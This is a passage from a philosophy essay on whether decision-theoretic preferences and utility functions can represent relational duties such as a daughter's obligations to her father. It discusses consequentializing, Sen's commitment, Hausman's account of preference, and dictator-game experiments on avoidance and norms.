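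Dietrich and List's main example is Williams's story of Jim, who arrives as an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people. The captain offers to spare nine if Jim kills one himself. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should accept. Dietrich and List add the property "the option involves an act of killing by the chooser" and rank any set of properties containing it below any set without it, so Jim must refuse. If the captain is the one choosing, the same ranking means he must not kill the ten.

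Ana's case works in the same way. One relevant property is the number of neglected fathers, which scores −1 for each. The other is "the chooser neglects her own father", which subtracts another 2. Visiting her father scores −2 and persuading Femi and Gus scores −3, as before. But now everyone can use the same short list, because "own" refers to Ana's father when Ana chooses and to Femi's when Femi does.

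Dietrich and List distinguish properties that belong to an option itself from those it has only in relation to a context, which may include the person choosing. They call a theory consequentialist only if all the properties it treats as relevant belong to the options themselves. Ana's duty fails this test because whether an outcome involves neglecting one's own father depends on who is choosing. Dreier, by contrast, counts agent-relative theories as consequentialist. The disagreement is partly about the label "consequentialist", and both sides agree that an account of such duties must refer to the agent.

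The framework also shows that theories can give the same verdict in every case but different reasons for it. Suppose three people agree about what everyone should do in every case, including that Ana should visit her father. One believes he has a claim on her as his daughter, another that God commands the visit, and a third that the resulting outcome is best relative to her. Dietrich and List compare this with science, where rival theories can fit all the same observations. Dreier thinks the differences between such theories matter little. Dietrich and List reply that they should matter to anyone who cares about moral reasons, since a moral theory is supposed to identify both which acts are right and what makes them right.

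The rewriting also works in reverse. Hurley shows that theories that fit a consequentialist framework can be "deontologized", or restated in terms of duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by assuming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure. So being able to rewrite Ana's duty as a ranking is no evidence that the ranking is more fundamental than the duty.

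In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz finds a gap in Dietrich and List's account. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters would predict the same choice. To rule it out, we must already know that colour isn't her reason. Similarly, the framework can represent Ana as visiting her father because he is her father, but we can't infer that reason from her visits.

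### How finely may we describe an outcome?

All these methods depend on freedom to describe outcomes in detail. Splitting "Saturday with her father" in two was enough to remove a cycle from Ana's preferences, and in *Weighing Goods* (1991) John Broome asked where such splitting would end. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would look cowardly. If we split "home" according to what he turned down, his cycle becomes an orderly ranking:

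$$\text{home, not Rome} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountains} \succ \text{home, not mountains}.$$

One way to limit such splitting is Broome's test, under which outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Another, which he also suggests, is to allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes whose differences are not worth caring about. He thinks neither remedy is open to followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that reason requires only consistency. They must either give up that view or accept that consistency puts no limit on what people may choose.

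He also worried about comparisons that nobody could ever face. Maurice's new ranking puts "home, not Rome" above the mountains, but he can never choose between these two, because staying at home when the mountains are on offer means turning down the mountains, not Rome. Dreier, replying on the Humeans' behalf, treats such impossible comparisons as a useful test. If Maurice would rank the outcomes this way in imagination, he really does care about what he turns down, and his choices are rational. His choices are irrational if he simply failed to notice that his preferences form a cycle.

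Mamou answers with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would rank "home, not Rome" above the mountains, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes a person's description of her options as given, and that we need a separate theory of which descriptions are legitimate.

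Ana's duties produce many comparisons of this kind. Missing a visit to help Ben move house is not the same as missing one to get a haircut, so in a fine-grained ranking "visits her father instead of helping Ben" and "visits her father instead of getting a haircut" are different outcomes. She can never choose between them. Nor can anyone offer her a lottery with the second as its prize, because by accepting the lottery she would turn down something other than a haircut. We therefore cannot get all the numbers that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires from her choices. She would have to supply some by judging how much better one outcome is than another, which is possible only if we treat preferences as judgements rather than records of choices.

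Schwarz accepts detailed outcomes and would keep the expected-utility rule, looking instead for useful restrictions on the utility function. He concedes that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the strategy of redescribing outcomes case by case. That seems the right approach for relationships too, since a description that is reasonable for one of Ana's duties may be ad hoc for another.

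### Is the rewriting trivial?

Critics object that if a method can turn any theory into a ranking, we learn nothing about a theory by applying it. If "best" means "what one ought to bring about", the advice to bring about the best outcome is empty. Dietrich and List illustrate this with an example from Amartya Sen. At a dinner party it is impolite to take the biggest slice of cake, so a guest may take the medium slice if there is a larger one, but not if the only other slice is small. No ranking of slices fits both verdicts. We can easily construct a ranking if we describe each slice together with everything else on the plate, so that no option appears in two situations, but that ranking is only a long list of the original verdicts.

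Defenders answer differently depending on what they want to use the ranking for. Dreier accepts that the rewriting changes nothing of substance. He thinks a duty and its counterpart ranking are like the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories matters less than philosophers suppose. This defends the representation but gives up the claim that preferences explain Ana's duty.

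Seth Lazar consequentializes a theory of duty so that he can apply decision theory when people don't know all the facts. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Ana's sister is already with their father this weekend, in which case Ana would not be neglecting him by staying away. Going to her father still scores −2, since Femi and Gus stay at home. Persuading them now has an expected score of $0.7 \times (-3) = -2.1$, which is slightly lower, so she should go to her father.

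This is useful, but the result depends on a number that Ana's duty doesn't provide. Her original duty, which involved no uncertainty, shows only that her own neglect counts for more than neglect by two other people. A weight of 2.5 would fit that duty as well as 3, and would give persuasion an expected score of −1.75, which means she should go to Femi and Gus. To apply the method, Ana must also judge how much risk of neglect is acceptable.

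Douglas Portmore and others believe that an act is right because of the agent's reasons to prefer its outcome, so for them the ranking of outcomes is more than a convenient notation. They compare their judgements about duties with their judgements about what people ought to prefer, and revise both until they fit, rather than simply copying the ranking from the duties. Some duties may not survive this revision, which makes the theory less trivial but also means it may not capture every relational duty.

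### What a ranking cannot reproduce

Brown denies that every moral theory can be consequentialized. He defines consequentialism as the view that right acts are those that maximize a single complete ranking of possible worlds, and proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions. First, the same acts must be right whoever is choosing. Second, every situation must contain at least one right act. Third, if one option is right and another wrong in some situation, the second must never be right where the first is available.

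Ana's duty to her own father violates the requirement of neutrality between agents. Brown considers using agent-relative rankings instead, but objects that too many of them fit the same verdicts. The verdicts about what Ana and Femi should each do don't determine how an outcome's value relative to Ana compares with its value relative to Femi. This is a serious objection if the aim is to find a single good that everyone ought to maximize. It matters less for decision theory, which has always allowed people to have different preferences without settling how those preferences compare between people.

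A different problem arises if Ana can face a choice where every option is wrong. Suppose her father and her daughter both need her in the same hour, and she will wrong one of them whatever she does. Unless it is circular, a complete ranking of a finite set of options has something at the top, so it implies that some act is right. A circular ranking, in which every option has a better one, avoids this implication, but no utility function can represent it. Brown and Dreier both reject such dilemmas, and many people would agree that Ana does nothing wrong if she makes the best choice she can. Those who think she still owes someone an apology can accept the ranking as a guide to what she should do, but it leaves out the apology.

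Brown's last condition conflicts with duties to do enough. He discusses an invented theory that counts an act as right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. A similar rule might require Ana to visit her father at least 80 per cent as often as she could. If she can manage 8, 10 or 12 visits this season, she needs at least 9.6, so 10 is acceptable and 8 is not. If she can manage 6, 8 or 10, she needs at least 8, so 8 and 10 are both acceptable. No fixed ranking can place 10 visits above 8 in the first case and equal to 8 in the second.

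A defender can describe the 8 visits differently in each case, perhaps as "neglectful" in one and "doing her best within reason" in the other. That is plausible here, because her father might well care how much of her spare time she gives him. But the defence now depends on the details of the duty. Some duties can't be rewritten as preferences if the descriptions are fixed. Every duty can be if the descriptions are unlimited, but only because the ranking has become a list of verdicts.

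### Does "good relative to Ana" mean anything?

Schroeder accepts that agent-relative rankings have the right form but doubts that they rank anything we understand. They can't rank what is good *for* Ana, because duties often require people to do what is worse for themselves. They also can't rank what is good *from Ana's point of view*, if this means what she believes to be good. The three cases of neglect are alike, so if Ana believed that hers was worse than the other two together, her belief would be false.

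Schroeder argues that if "good relative to" is only a technical term, we could just as well tell people to bring about whatever is most "orange relative to" them. The theory would be the same, but nobody would find it attractive. Consequentialism appeals to many people because it seems odd to forbid anyone to do what is best. A theory that forbids Ana to reduce the total number of neglected fathers forbids her to do what is best, whatever its defenders call the ranking. Schroeder therefore rejects what he calls Dreier's Conjecture, that agent-relative consequentialism is so compelling that we should charitably assume everybody already believes it.

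Portmore and Michael Smith answer that one outcome is better relative to Ana if she has more reason to prefer it. This is much easier to understand. As Dreier points out, it seems fitting for one parent to care most about the safety of her own children and for another to care most about the safety of his. If the claim is only that Ana *does* prefer visiting her father, it isn't mysterious at all, since ordinary preferences belong to particular people.

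But her duty holds even if she doesn't prefer to fulfill it. If she weighs everything up and callously decides she would rather go to the beach, her actual ranking puts the beach first. To capture the duty, we need the ranking she *ought* to have, and a utility function derived from her choices won't give us that.

### Which comes first, the duty or the preference?

If we ask why Ana ought to prefer the outcome in which she visits, the natural answer is that neglecting her father would be wrong. The ranking would then depend on the duty it was supposed to explain. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made this objection in the first half of the twentieth century, arguing that if a broken promise is a bad thing, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong.

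Defenders say that we can judge what people ought to prefer independently of what anyone ought to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. A mother whose child is in the smaller group should hope that he saves that group, even if he ought to save the larger one. So what one person ought to prefer can differ from what another ought to do. But Ana's preference is about her own act, and a difference there is a problem for defenders. If a mother ought to turn her daughter in to the police but ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't, a consequentialist has to give up one of these judgements.

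Another version of the charge is that the theory makes Ana self-absorbed. If she visits because *she* must not be guilty of neglect, she seems more concerned with her own record than with her father. Christopher Howard raises this objection in the case of killing one person to save five. Portmore can reply that her father's claim on her is why she ought to prefer visiting him, and that this preference is why she ought to visit. Her preference then comes from her concern for him.

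The reply answers the charge of self-absorption, but it concedes most of the critics' point. If the father's claim explains what Ana ought to prefer, then the relationship ultimately explains her duty, and her preference is only an intermediate step. Whether his claim could itself come from something Ana wants or chose is a separate question.

### When people refuse to trade

A ranking that includes duties implies rates of exchange between them and everything else. Some people reject such exchanges. In experiments that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, subjects read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock called this a taboo trade-off because it sets something sacred against money. Even when the administrator saved the boy, subjects thought less of him if he deliberated for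 a long time than if he decided quickly. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating.

The subjects plainly ranked the boy above the money, but they objected to treating the question as open. So the experiment doesn't count against representing sacred values with a utility function. It is better evidence that people don't want one another to deliberate with such a function, at least when it includes a price.

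Economists encounter refusals more directly when they survey people about the environment. They may ask how much someone would pay to protect a wetland, or how much compensation she would accept for its loss. Some people decline to answer, or write "zero" even though they care about the place. Researchers call these protest answers and often exclude them from their estimates. The person may think the polluter should pay, distrust the agency that would collect the money, or believe the wetland isn't the sort of thing that has a price.

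Refusing a price doesn't always conflict with utility theory. Suppose Ana would refuse any sum offered to her for never seeing her father again. If she would still take a well-paid job that slightly raised the risk of losing touch with him, she just puts a very high value on their relationship. She may also be willing to miss a Saturday with him for a day's paid work, but refuse the same sum from someone who wants to pay her to stay away. These preferences can be consistent, because being paid to avoid her father is a different outcome from being busy, and most people would find that distinction reasonable.

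If Ana also refuses every gamble that adds to the chance of deserting him, her preferences violate continuity. One could try to represent them with an infinite penalty. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, under which each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. But a 1 per cent chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a 99 per cent chance, so Ana's utility function would give her no reason to choose the safer course. A better representation ranks options by the chance of desertion and uses everything else only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but almost anything she does might slightly change that chance, so little else in her life would ever affect her decisions.

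Completeness fails when Ana can't rank two options, even as equally good. Suppose she can't say whether she would rather keep up her weekly visits or take a job abroad. If she were indifferent, another hundred dollars a year should make her choose the job. If it doesn't, she has no common measure for the two options. No single utility function then represents her preferences, though a set of functions might, with Ana preferring one option only when all of them rank it higher.

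A protest answer could come from any of these attitudes. Someone who writes "zero" may have an ordinary utility function but object to the survey, may have a duty she would not risk breaching for anything, or may have no settled ranking. To find out which, researchers would have to ask about small risks and small improvements as well as prices, and ask people why they refused.

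## Is acting on a commitment still acting on one's own preferences?

A preference ranking could match all of Ana's obligations to her father and still misdescribe why she visits him. Suppose she is tired one Saturday and would enjoy the beach more, but visits him because she thinks she should. Defenders of decision theory say that, all things considered, she preferred to visit. Amartya Sen thought this description hides a separate kind of motive, which he called commitment.

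### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen distinguishes commitment from sympathy, in which other people's welfare affects one's own. In his example, someone who is sickened by hearing about torture feels sympathy, while someone who feels no worse off but thinks it is wrong and is ready to help stop it shows commitment. Ana sympathizes with her father when his loneliness makes her miserable, which interdependent utilities can describe well. She acts from commitment when she visits because he has a claim on her, whether or not the visit will make her feel better.

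Sen also tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second boy points out that the first has the apple he would have chosen. Sen replies that the first boy would have lost nothing if he had wanted the small apple out of sympathy. The boy's anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, at some loss to himself.

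A defender of decision theory can describe the outcomes in more detail. Getting the small apple by politely choosing it differs from getting it because someone else grabbed the large one, and it seems reasonable to prefer the first. The boy's preferences are then consistent. But this description counts good manners as part of the outcome, so it supports Sen's claim that the boy cares about more than apples and his own welfare.

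A person can act from commitment without expecting to end up worse off. Sen at first describes a committed choice as one that a person expects to leave her worse off than some alternative would. He then widens the definition to include acts that are best for her but that she would have chosen even if they weren't. Ana may therefore be acting from commitment when she visits her father on a Saturday and enjoys his company, if she would have gone even without enjoying it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for choosing, not in how much welfare she expects. He also qualifies Sen's remark that acting on sympathy is in a sense egoistic. Ana may feel better when her father cheers up, even if that isn't why she visited him.

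The distinction matters to anyone who uses choices to measure welfare. The feature of commitment that most concerned Sen, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), is that it drives a "wedge" between what people choose and what is good for them. If Ana spends every weekend caring for her father until she is exhausted, we can't infer that this is the best life available to her. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, adds that commitments are not always admirable. Group loyalty can serve a bad cause, and oppressed people may come to believe they deserve to be treated as inferior. A daughter might give up her weekends only because her family has taught her that her brothers' time matters more.

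### Three assumptions about self-interest

Sen later divided the economist's idea of self-interest into three assumptions, which Davis (2004), in *Identity and Commitment*, sets out:

- **Self-centred welfare.** How well a person's life goes depends only on what she consumes and what else her own life contains, and other people's fortunes make no difference to it.
- **Self-welfare goal.** The one thing a person aims at is the greatest possible welfare for herself.
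- **Self-goal choice.** Whatever a person's goals may be, she chooses only what serves them.

Someone can reject one of these and keep the others. If Ana is happier when Ben is happy, her welfare is not self-centred, but she might still pursue only her own welfare. If she also wants her father to be comfortable even when this makes her own life worse, she has a goal other than her own welfare, but it is still her goal. A utility function can represent her preferences in both cases.

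Rejecting self-goal choice is more radical. As Cudd points out, the theory of rational action as maximization still applies as long as commitments give people goals of their own to pursue. But if Ana can act on somebody else's goal without adopting it, we can't predict what she will do from even a complete and generous list of her own goals. Sen accepts this consequence in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), arguing that people can follow rules that take them beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others.

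His example is a passenger enjoying the sun from a window seat on a plane. The man beside him asks him to lower the shade so that he can see his screen and play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and would rather have the sun, but he lowers the shade. He does so only because he thinks he shouldn't stand in the way of someone else's aims, not because he shares the man's aim.

Friendship often involves something similar. Ben wants to paint his kitchen orange. Ana thinks the color is hideous and has told him so, but it is his kitchen, and she spends an afternoon helping him paint it.

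### Can Ana act on a goal that isn't hers?

Philip Pettit finds Sen's claim puzzling. On the usual philosophical account of action, people do what they believe will achieve something they desire. To pick up the brush, Ana must at least want to paint the wall. Pettit accepts that commitments can change people's goals, but doubts that they can lead people to act without pursuing any goal of their own.

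*Construing Sen on commitment* (2005) interprets Sen as assuming that people who act on their beliefs and desires can reason only from standing goals that fit together in a system. What Sen calls commitment would then be forming a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that puts another person's good first. For example, Ana had no standing interest in orange kitchens, but when Ben asks for help, she forms the goal of painting his and drops it when the job is done.

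If this is right, Sen and Pettit disagree partly about the word "goal". Sen means the aims Ana already had, while Pettit means whatever guides her action. In Pettit's sense, Ana can hardly do anything intentionally without a goal. But a substantive issue remains, because a utility function based only on Ana's earlier goals would not predict that she helps with the kitchen. A defender can add to it a standing preference for helping friends with whatever they want. That may be accurate if Ana thinks of herself as someone who helps her friends. It is less accurate if she simply responds to Ben and would find it odd to hear that he had given her a chance to pursue a general aim.

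Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma. If a commitment comes from outside Ana's own motives, the act isn't really hers, but if it comes from inside, it seems to be one of her goals after all. Cudd answers that some commitments are tacit, so they regulate what people do without becoming conscious or explicit. When Ben leaves the room, for example, Ana doesn't read the letters on his table. Reading them never occurs to her, so respecting his privacy isn't a goal she is pursuing. If somebody asked, though, she would recognize the rule as her own.

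A utility function can assign a very low utility to reading Ben's letters and predict that his friend won't read them. But this makes it look as if she considered reading them and decided against it, and many people would be unsettled to learn that a friend had considered it.

Davis emphasizes another way commitments can belong to a person. Sen thinks people can examine their values and objectives, and ask what they should want as well as how to get it. Ana might ask whether her father needs her every Saturday, or whether she goes because she has never dared to stop. A preference ranking can record her answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

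### Hausman's definition of preference

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks Sen's examples require a clearer definition of preference rather than a new theory of choice. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options against each other, and subjective because they depend on how the person herself understands those options. They are total because they include everything that affects her choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. On this definition, Ana's commitment to her father helps determine her preferences, so it can't compete with them. Peter and Schmid explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) that Hausman and Pettit agree with Sen that economists have neglected commitment, but think the standard theory has room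 for it.

For Hausman, a preference is a state of mind that produces a choice only in combination with beliefs, so a choice alone doesn't reveal it. His definition therefore differs from the one Sen ridiculed in *Rational Fools*, which equates preferences with choices. Under that definition, Sen wrote, an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximize their own utility as long as they are consistent. The theory explains their behaviour by preferences that it has defined by that same behaviour.

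Hausman includes every consideration in a person's preferences mainly because economists want to predict what people will do. Suppose one of the housemates in the prisoner's dilemma cleans because she thinks it is her duty. If the payoffs leave out her sense of duty, economists will predict her choice wrongly. Hausman would say that the payoffs were wrong and that she was never in a prisoner's dilemma. He also asks what determines choices if preferences and beliefs don't.

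Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, suggests that commitment could be part of the solution concept, the rule game theorists use to work out what players will do given their payoffs and beliefs. It could also be a constraint that rules out an option. Lehtinen agrees with Hausman that payoffs should include everything that motivates the players, but finds it hard to say which treatment of commitment is best. He is also unpersuaded by Hausman's claim that the passenger on the plane most prefers to lower the shade because he accepts the norms of courtesy. Lehtinen thinks this sounds right only to someone who has already agreed to use "preference" in Hausman's way.

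The choice between these models can affect predictions. If Ana's respect for Ben's privacy is a finite utility, a strong enough reason to read his letters will outweigh it, whereas no reason will if it is a constraint. Most people's commitments seem to lie between the two. Ana would never read the letters out of curiosity, but she might if Ben had disappeared and she feared for his life.

Erik Angner objects that Hausman's definition implies an implausible amount of thinking, because people would have to weigh every consideration to arrive at a total ranking. Hausman answers that an "evaluation" is just a ranking that influences choice, and that it may rest on a whim. He agrees that nobody has a complete and consistent ranking of everything. Economists assume one because it is a reasonable approximation when people face a few familiar options.

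Johanna Thoma objects that the preferences in decision theory are too fine-grained to be states of mind. An ordinary preference might be for coffee over tea, but the theory requires preferences between options as specific as coffee and tea on the morning of a stressful meeting. She would identify preferences with what people choose or would choose. Hausman replies that actual choices are no more fine-grained than ordinary preferences, and that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. Saying what Ana would choose means predicting how she would act if she believed she had the option, and that prediction depends on her state of mind.

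Hausman accepts a criticism from Francesco Guala, who argues that committees, animals and robots can have preferences too. An account based on mental states covers only human preferences.

Hausman defends total preferences as a modelling choice that suits much of economics. His most important concession for relational values is that it is a very poor choice for understanding how people deliberate. He and Sen agree about why the passenger lowers the shade, and their disagreement about whether to call the result a preference is mostly verbal. Under Hausman's definition, a utility function can represent Ana's commitment, but explaining the commitment would require an account of how she forms her preferences, which most economists leave to others.

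### Anderson on reasons that people share

Elizabeth Anderson's disagreement with the standard theory is harder to settle by defining terms. In a 2001 comment on Sen's work, she argued that people must know who they are before they can know which principle it is rational to act on. Someone who sees herself as a member of a group can ask what the group has reason to do, and then act on a principle that would make sense for all its members.

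In the earlier example, neither sister visits their father because making a visit is a burden of 3 to her and a benefit of only 2. Suppose they come to see themselves as jointly responsible for him and decide that each should visit once. Ana, one of the sisters, now has a reason to go because the visit is her share of what they should do. Her preference about who visits has not changed. She would still like it best if her sister went and she stayed home, since she would get the benefit without the burden.

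Anderson made a related criticism of rational-choice accounts of social norms. On these accounts, a self-interested person may see that everyone would benefit if everyone followed a norm, yet have no reason to follow it herself without some reward or penalty. Ana's sister would therefore visit to avoid Ana's reproach, whereas in Anderson's view she can visit because it is her turn.

Hausman could say that once the sisters have talked, each ranks "doing my share" above staying at home. This describes their behaviour correctly. But if Anderson is right, they rank it higher because they have already decided what they should do together, so the preference comes at the end of their reasoning. Anderson's claim about how they think could be false, since each sister may only want to avoid a quarrel. Schmid takes up Anderson's idea and links committed action to shared goals.

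### Paying to leave unnoticed

Philosophers stipulate the motives in these examples. Experimenters have tried to find out how much generosity comes from wanting others to do well and how much from feeling that one has to respond to them.

Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) used a dictator game with 10 dollars to divide between strangers. After the dictators had chosen a division, but before the recipients learned of it, the experimenters unexpectedly gave the dictators the option to take 9 dollars and leave. If a dictator accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game. In the first study, 11 of 40 dictators accepted.

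Accepting 9 dollars to leave makes no sense for a dictator who cares only about who gets how much money. A selfish dictator should keep all 10 dollars, and a generous one could keep 9 and give the other dollar away. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula for people who dislike inequality, leaving has a utility of $9 - 9\beta$. Keeping everything has a utility of $10 - 10\beta$, which is higher whenever $\beta$ is below 1, as they assume.

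In a second study, 9 of 21 dictators took the 9 dollars and left the game. The experimenters told another 24 dictators that recipients would not know where any money came from, even if the dictator stayed. Only 1 of them paid to leave. Many dictators in the first group probably wanted to avoid letting down someone who knew they could have given more.

Tomas Broberg, Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson (2007) asked dictators to name the smallest payment for which they would leave the game. On average, they would leave for 82 per cent of the amount they could have divided. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) found similar avoidance outside the laboratory. They sent fundraisers door to door and left flyers at some houses beforehand with the time of the visit. The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 per cent. When the flyer had a "do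 not disturb" box to tick, donations fell by 28 to 42 per cent.

A dictator who leaves quietly shows little sympathy for the recipient and little commitment to sharing, since someone committed to sharing would stay and share. Ana would be in a similar position if she ignored Ben's call on Friday night because she guessed he was about to ask for help with his move. She would have said yes if she had answered. Such avoidance isn't always hypocritical. Some obligations arise only when somebody asks, and Ana may feel that she owes a stranger nothing until then. It would be more troubling if she treated an old friend this way.

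### Choosing not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) gave 19 dictators a choice between two options. Option A paid the dictator 6 dollars and the other person 1, and option B paid each of them 5. Fourteen dictators chose B.

For another group, the experimenters hid part of this information. Option A still paid the dictator 6 dollars and option B still paid 5, but the other person's payments might have been swapped, so that A paid him 5 and B paid him 1. Both arrangements were equally likely, and dictators could find out which one applied by clicking a button, at no cost. Of 32 dictators, 14 didn't click. Among the 16 dictators for whom the other person's payments had not been swapped, only 6 chose B.

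If the dictators in the first group had chosen B purely because they wanted the other person to do well, people like them should have clicked. Some people seem to have used ignorance as an excuse to take the larger payment. Ana could likewise avoid asking her father how his hospital appointment went, because bad news would mean cancelling her weekend.

Later evidence supports the main finding but complicates the explanation. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided information about how their choice affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when experimenters provided it. In experiments with 6,421 people, Christine Exley and Judd Kessler (2023) compared the usual choice with versions in which avoiding information could not protect anyone's image.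 Concern for one's image mattered, but much less than researchers might have expected. Some people who don't click to see the information may just be inattentive or in a hurry.

### Measuring what people think is appropriate

Such results led some economists to put norms directly into the utility function. But a norm can explain any behaviour if economists infer the norm from that same behaviour. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) avoided this problem by measuring norms separately. They described a dictator game to one group and asked them to rate how socially appropriate each choice was. Raters earned money if their answer matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say rather than their own opinion.

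Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to a scale from −1, for very inappropriate, to 1, for very appropriate. If a choice leaves a dictator with $m$ dollars and has a rating of $N$, her utility in a simple version of their model is

$$U = m + \gamma N,$$

where $\gamma$ is how much money she would give up to raise the rating by one point.

They compared the usual dictator game, in which the dictator starts with 10 dollars, with a version in which each player starts with 5 and the dictator can give or take. Both games allow the same final divisions. But raters thought it was worse to take the other player's 5 dollars than to give him nothing in the usual game, and dictators left the other player with more money in the version that allowed taking.

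Suppose an equal split is rated 0.9 in both games, keeping everything is rated −0.6 in the usual game, and taking everything is rated −1. With $\gamma = 3$, an equal split has a utility of $5 + 2.7 = 7.7$, keeping everything has $10 - 1.8 = 8.2$, and taking everything has $10 - 3 = 7$. The same dictator would therefore keep all the money in the usual game but split it equally in the other, which a formula that included only the final payments could not predict.

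Krupka and Weber found that people's willingness to pay for appropriate behaviour was fairly constant across several experiments, so estimates from one could help predict behaviour in another. Christian König-Kersting (2021) tested the rating method online with more than 1,200 participants and got much the same pattern of answers when he varied how prominent the matching task was.

### Does adding a norm explain the choice?

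Krupka and Weber measure norms separately from choices, so people's choices can contradict their model's predictions. The model therefore does more than redescribe those choices. But it doesn't explain why people follow norms. They may fear disapproval, want to think well of themselves, or believe that the norm is right.

Models of guilt are more specific. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) proposed that people dislike giving others less than they think those others expect. In a simple version, a dictator who keeps $m$ dollars and gives $y$ has utility

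$$U = m - g\max\{e - y,\, 0\},$$

where $e$ is what she thinks the recipient expects and $g$ is how strongly she feels guilt. Suppose that $e$ is 3 dollars. Keeping all 10 has a utility of $10 - 3g$, and giving 3 has a utility of 7. If she leaves quietly with 9, the recipient expects nothing, so her utility is 9. Anyone with $g$ above 1/3 should leave. When recipients don't know about the game, $e$ is 0 and she should stay and keep the 10 dollars. The model fits the pattern that Dana, Cain and Dawes found, and it provides a reason for it.

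People also follow rules when nobody seems to expect to benefit. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) had subjects guide a figure across a screen past a series of red lights. The stated rule was to wait for green, but every second of waiting cost the subject money and benefited no one. Those who waited longer also tended to give more in a dictator game. Some generosity may therefore come from a general willingness to follow rules, although these subjects may also have been trying to please the experimenter.

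These additions explain strangers' behaviour better than they explain Ana's. If guilt were her only motive, she would be relieved to learn that her father had stopped expecting her, because she could stay at home without feeling guilty. If she cared only about social norms, she would visit less once the neighbours decided that fortnightly visits were enough. But if she is committed to him, learning that he has given up hoping for a visit gives her a reason to go this weekend. An economist can add another term for what she owes him, but can't find its value by asking her father what he expects or the neighbours what they approve of.

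## Can preferences account for obligations nobody chose?

Critics of decision theory argue that some obligations aren't preferences. Ana did not choose to be a daughter, and they think she would still be obliged to look after her father if she stopped caring about him. It isn't clear, at least, that she would owe him any less. Her preferences would change, though, because they are an all-things-considered ranking, which depends on what she cares about. If the obligation can stay the same while her preferences change, it isn't one of her preferences and doesn't get its force from them.

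To test the argument, suppose Ana chooses to take a pill that removes her wish to look after her father, and any guilt about neglecting him, without changing her beliefs. The next day she still knows that he is her father and that he will spend the day alone, but she would rather be at the beach and has no second thoughts. Most people would say that she still ought to visit him, and many would add that she wronged him by taking the pill. The change in her wishes alone neither ends her obligation nor excuses her from meeting it, though other changes could. If her father moved in with his brother and had all the company he wanted, she might no longer need to visit, and if she were too ill to travel, she would have an excuse.

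Personal projects are different. If a pill removed Ana's wish to learn the cello, she would have no further reason to practise. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, holds that people may legitimately favour both their projects and their relationships, but that the reasons these provide differ in an important way. In a later essay he explained the difference in terms of who could complain, since someone who neglects his son wrongs the son but wrongs nobody by never finishing his novel.

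### Would the pill end the obligation?

The answer depends partly on why grown children owe their parents anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* describes several theories. According to debt theory, Ana must repay what her father invested in raising her unless he releases her, so the pill doesn't change what she owes. But the theory implies that she would have to repay him even if he were a billionaire who needed nothing, and it doesn't easily explain why she owes him anything for food and shelter he had a duty to provide. Gratitude theory bases the obligation on his benevolence towards her. The pill can't change that benevolence, although it may leave her unable to feel grateful for it.

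Jane English's friendship theory would make it easier for Ana to escape the obligation. English thought grown children owe their parents what they would owe a friend, and only while they share a voluntary, loving relationship. Simon Keller objects that nobody can excuse neglecting their parents by explaining that they have drifted apart: "You are stuck with your filial duties." Between these views, Jeske's *Filial duties* (2016) holds that we may owe our parents gratitude whatever happens, but that our most significant obligations to them come from intimacy, if there is any.

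Even on English's theory, taking one pill would hardly end a lifelong relationship overnight. If Ana stayed away for years, the relationship might fade, and the obligation with it. But the obligation would then depend on the state of the relationship, which her preferences about Saturdays don't determine.

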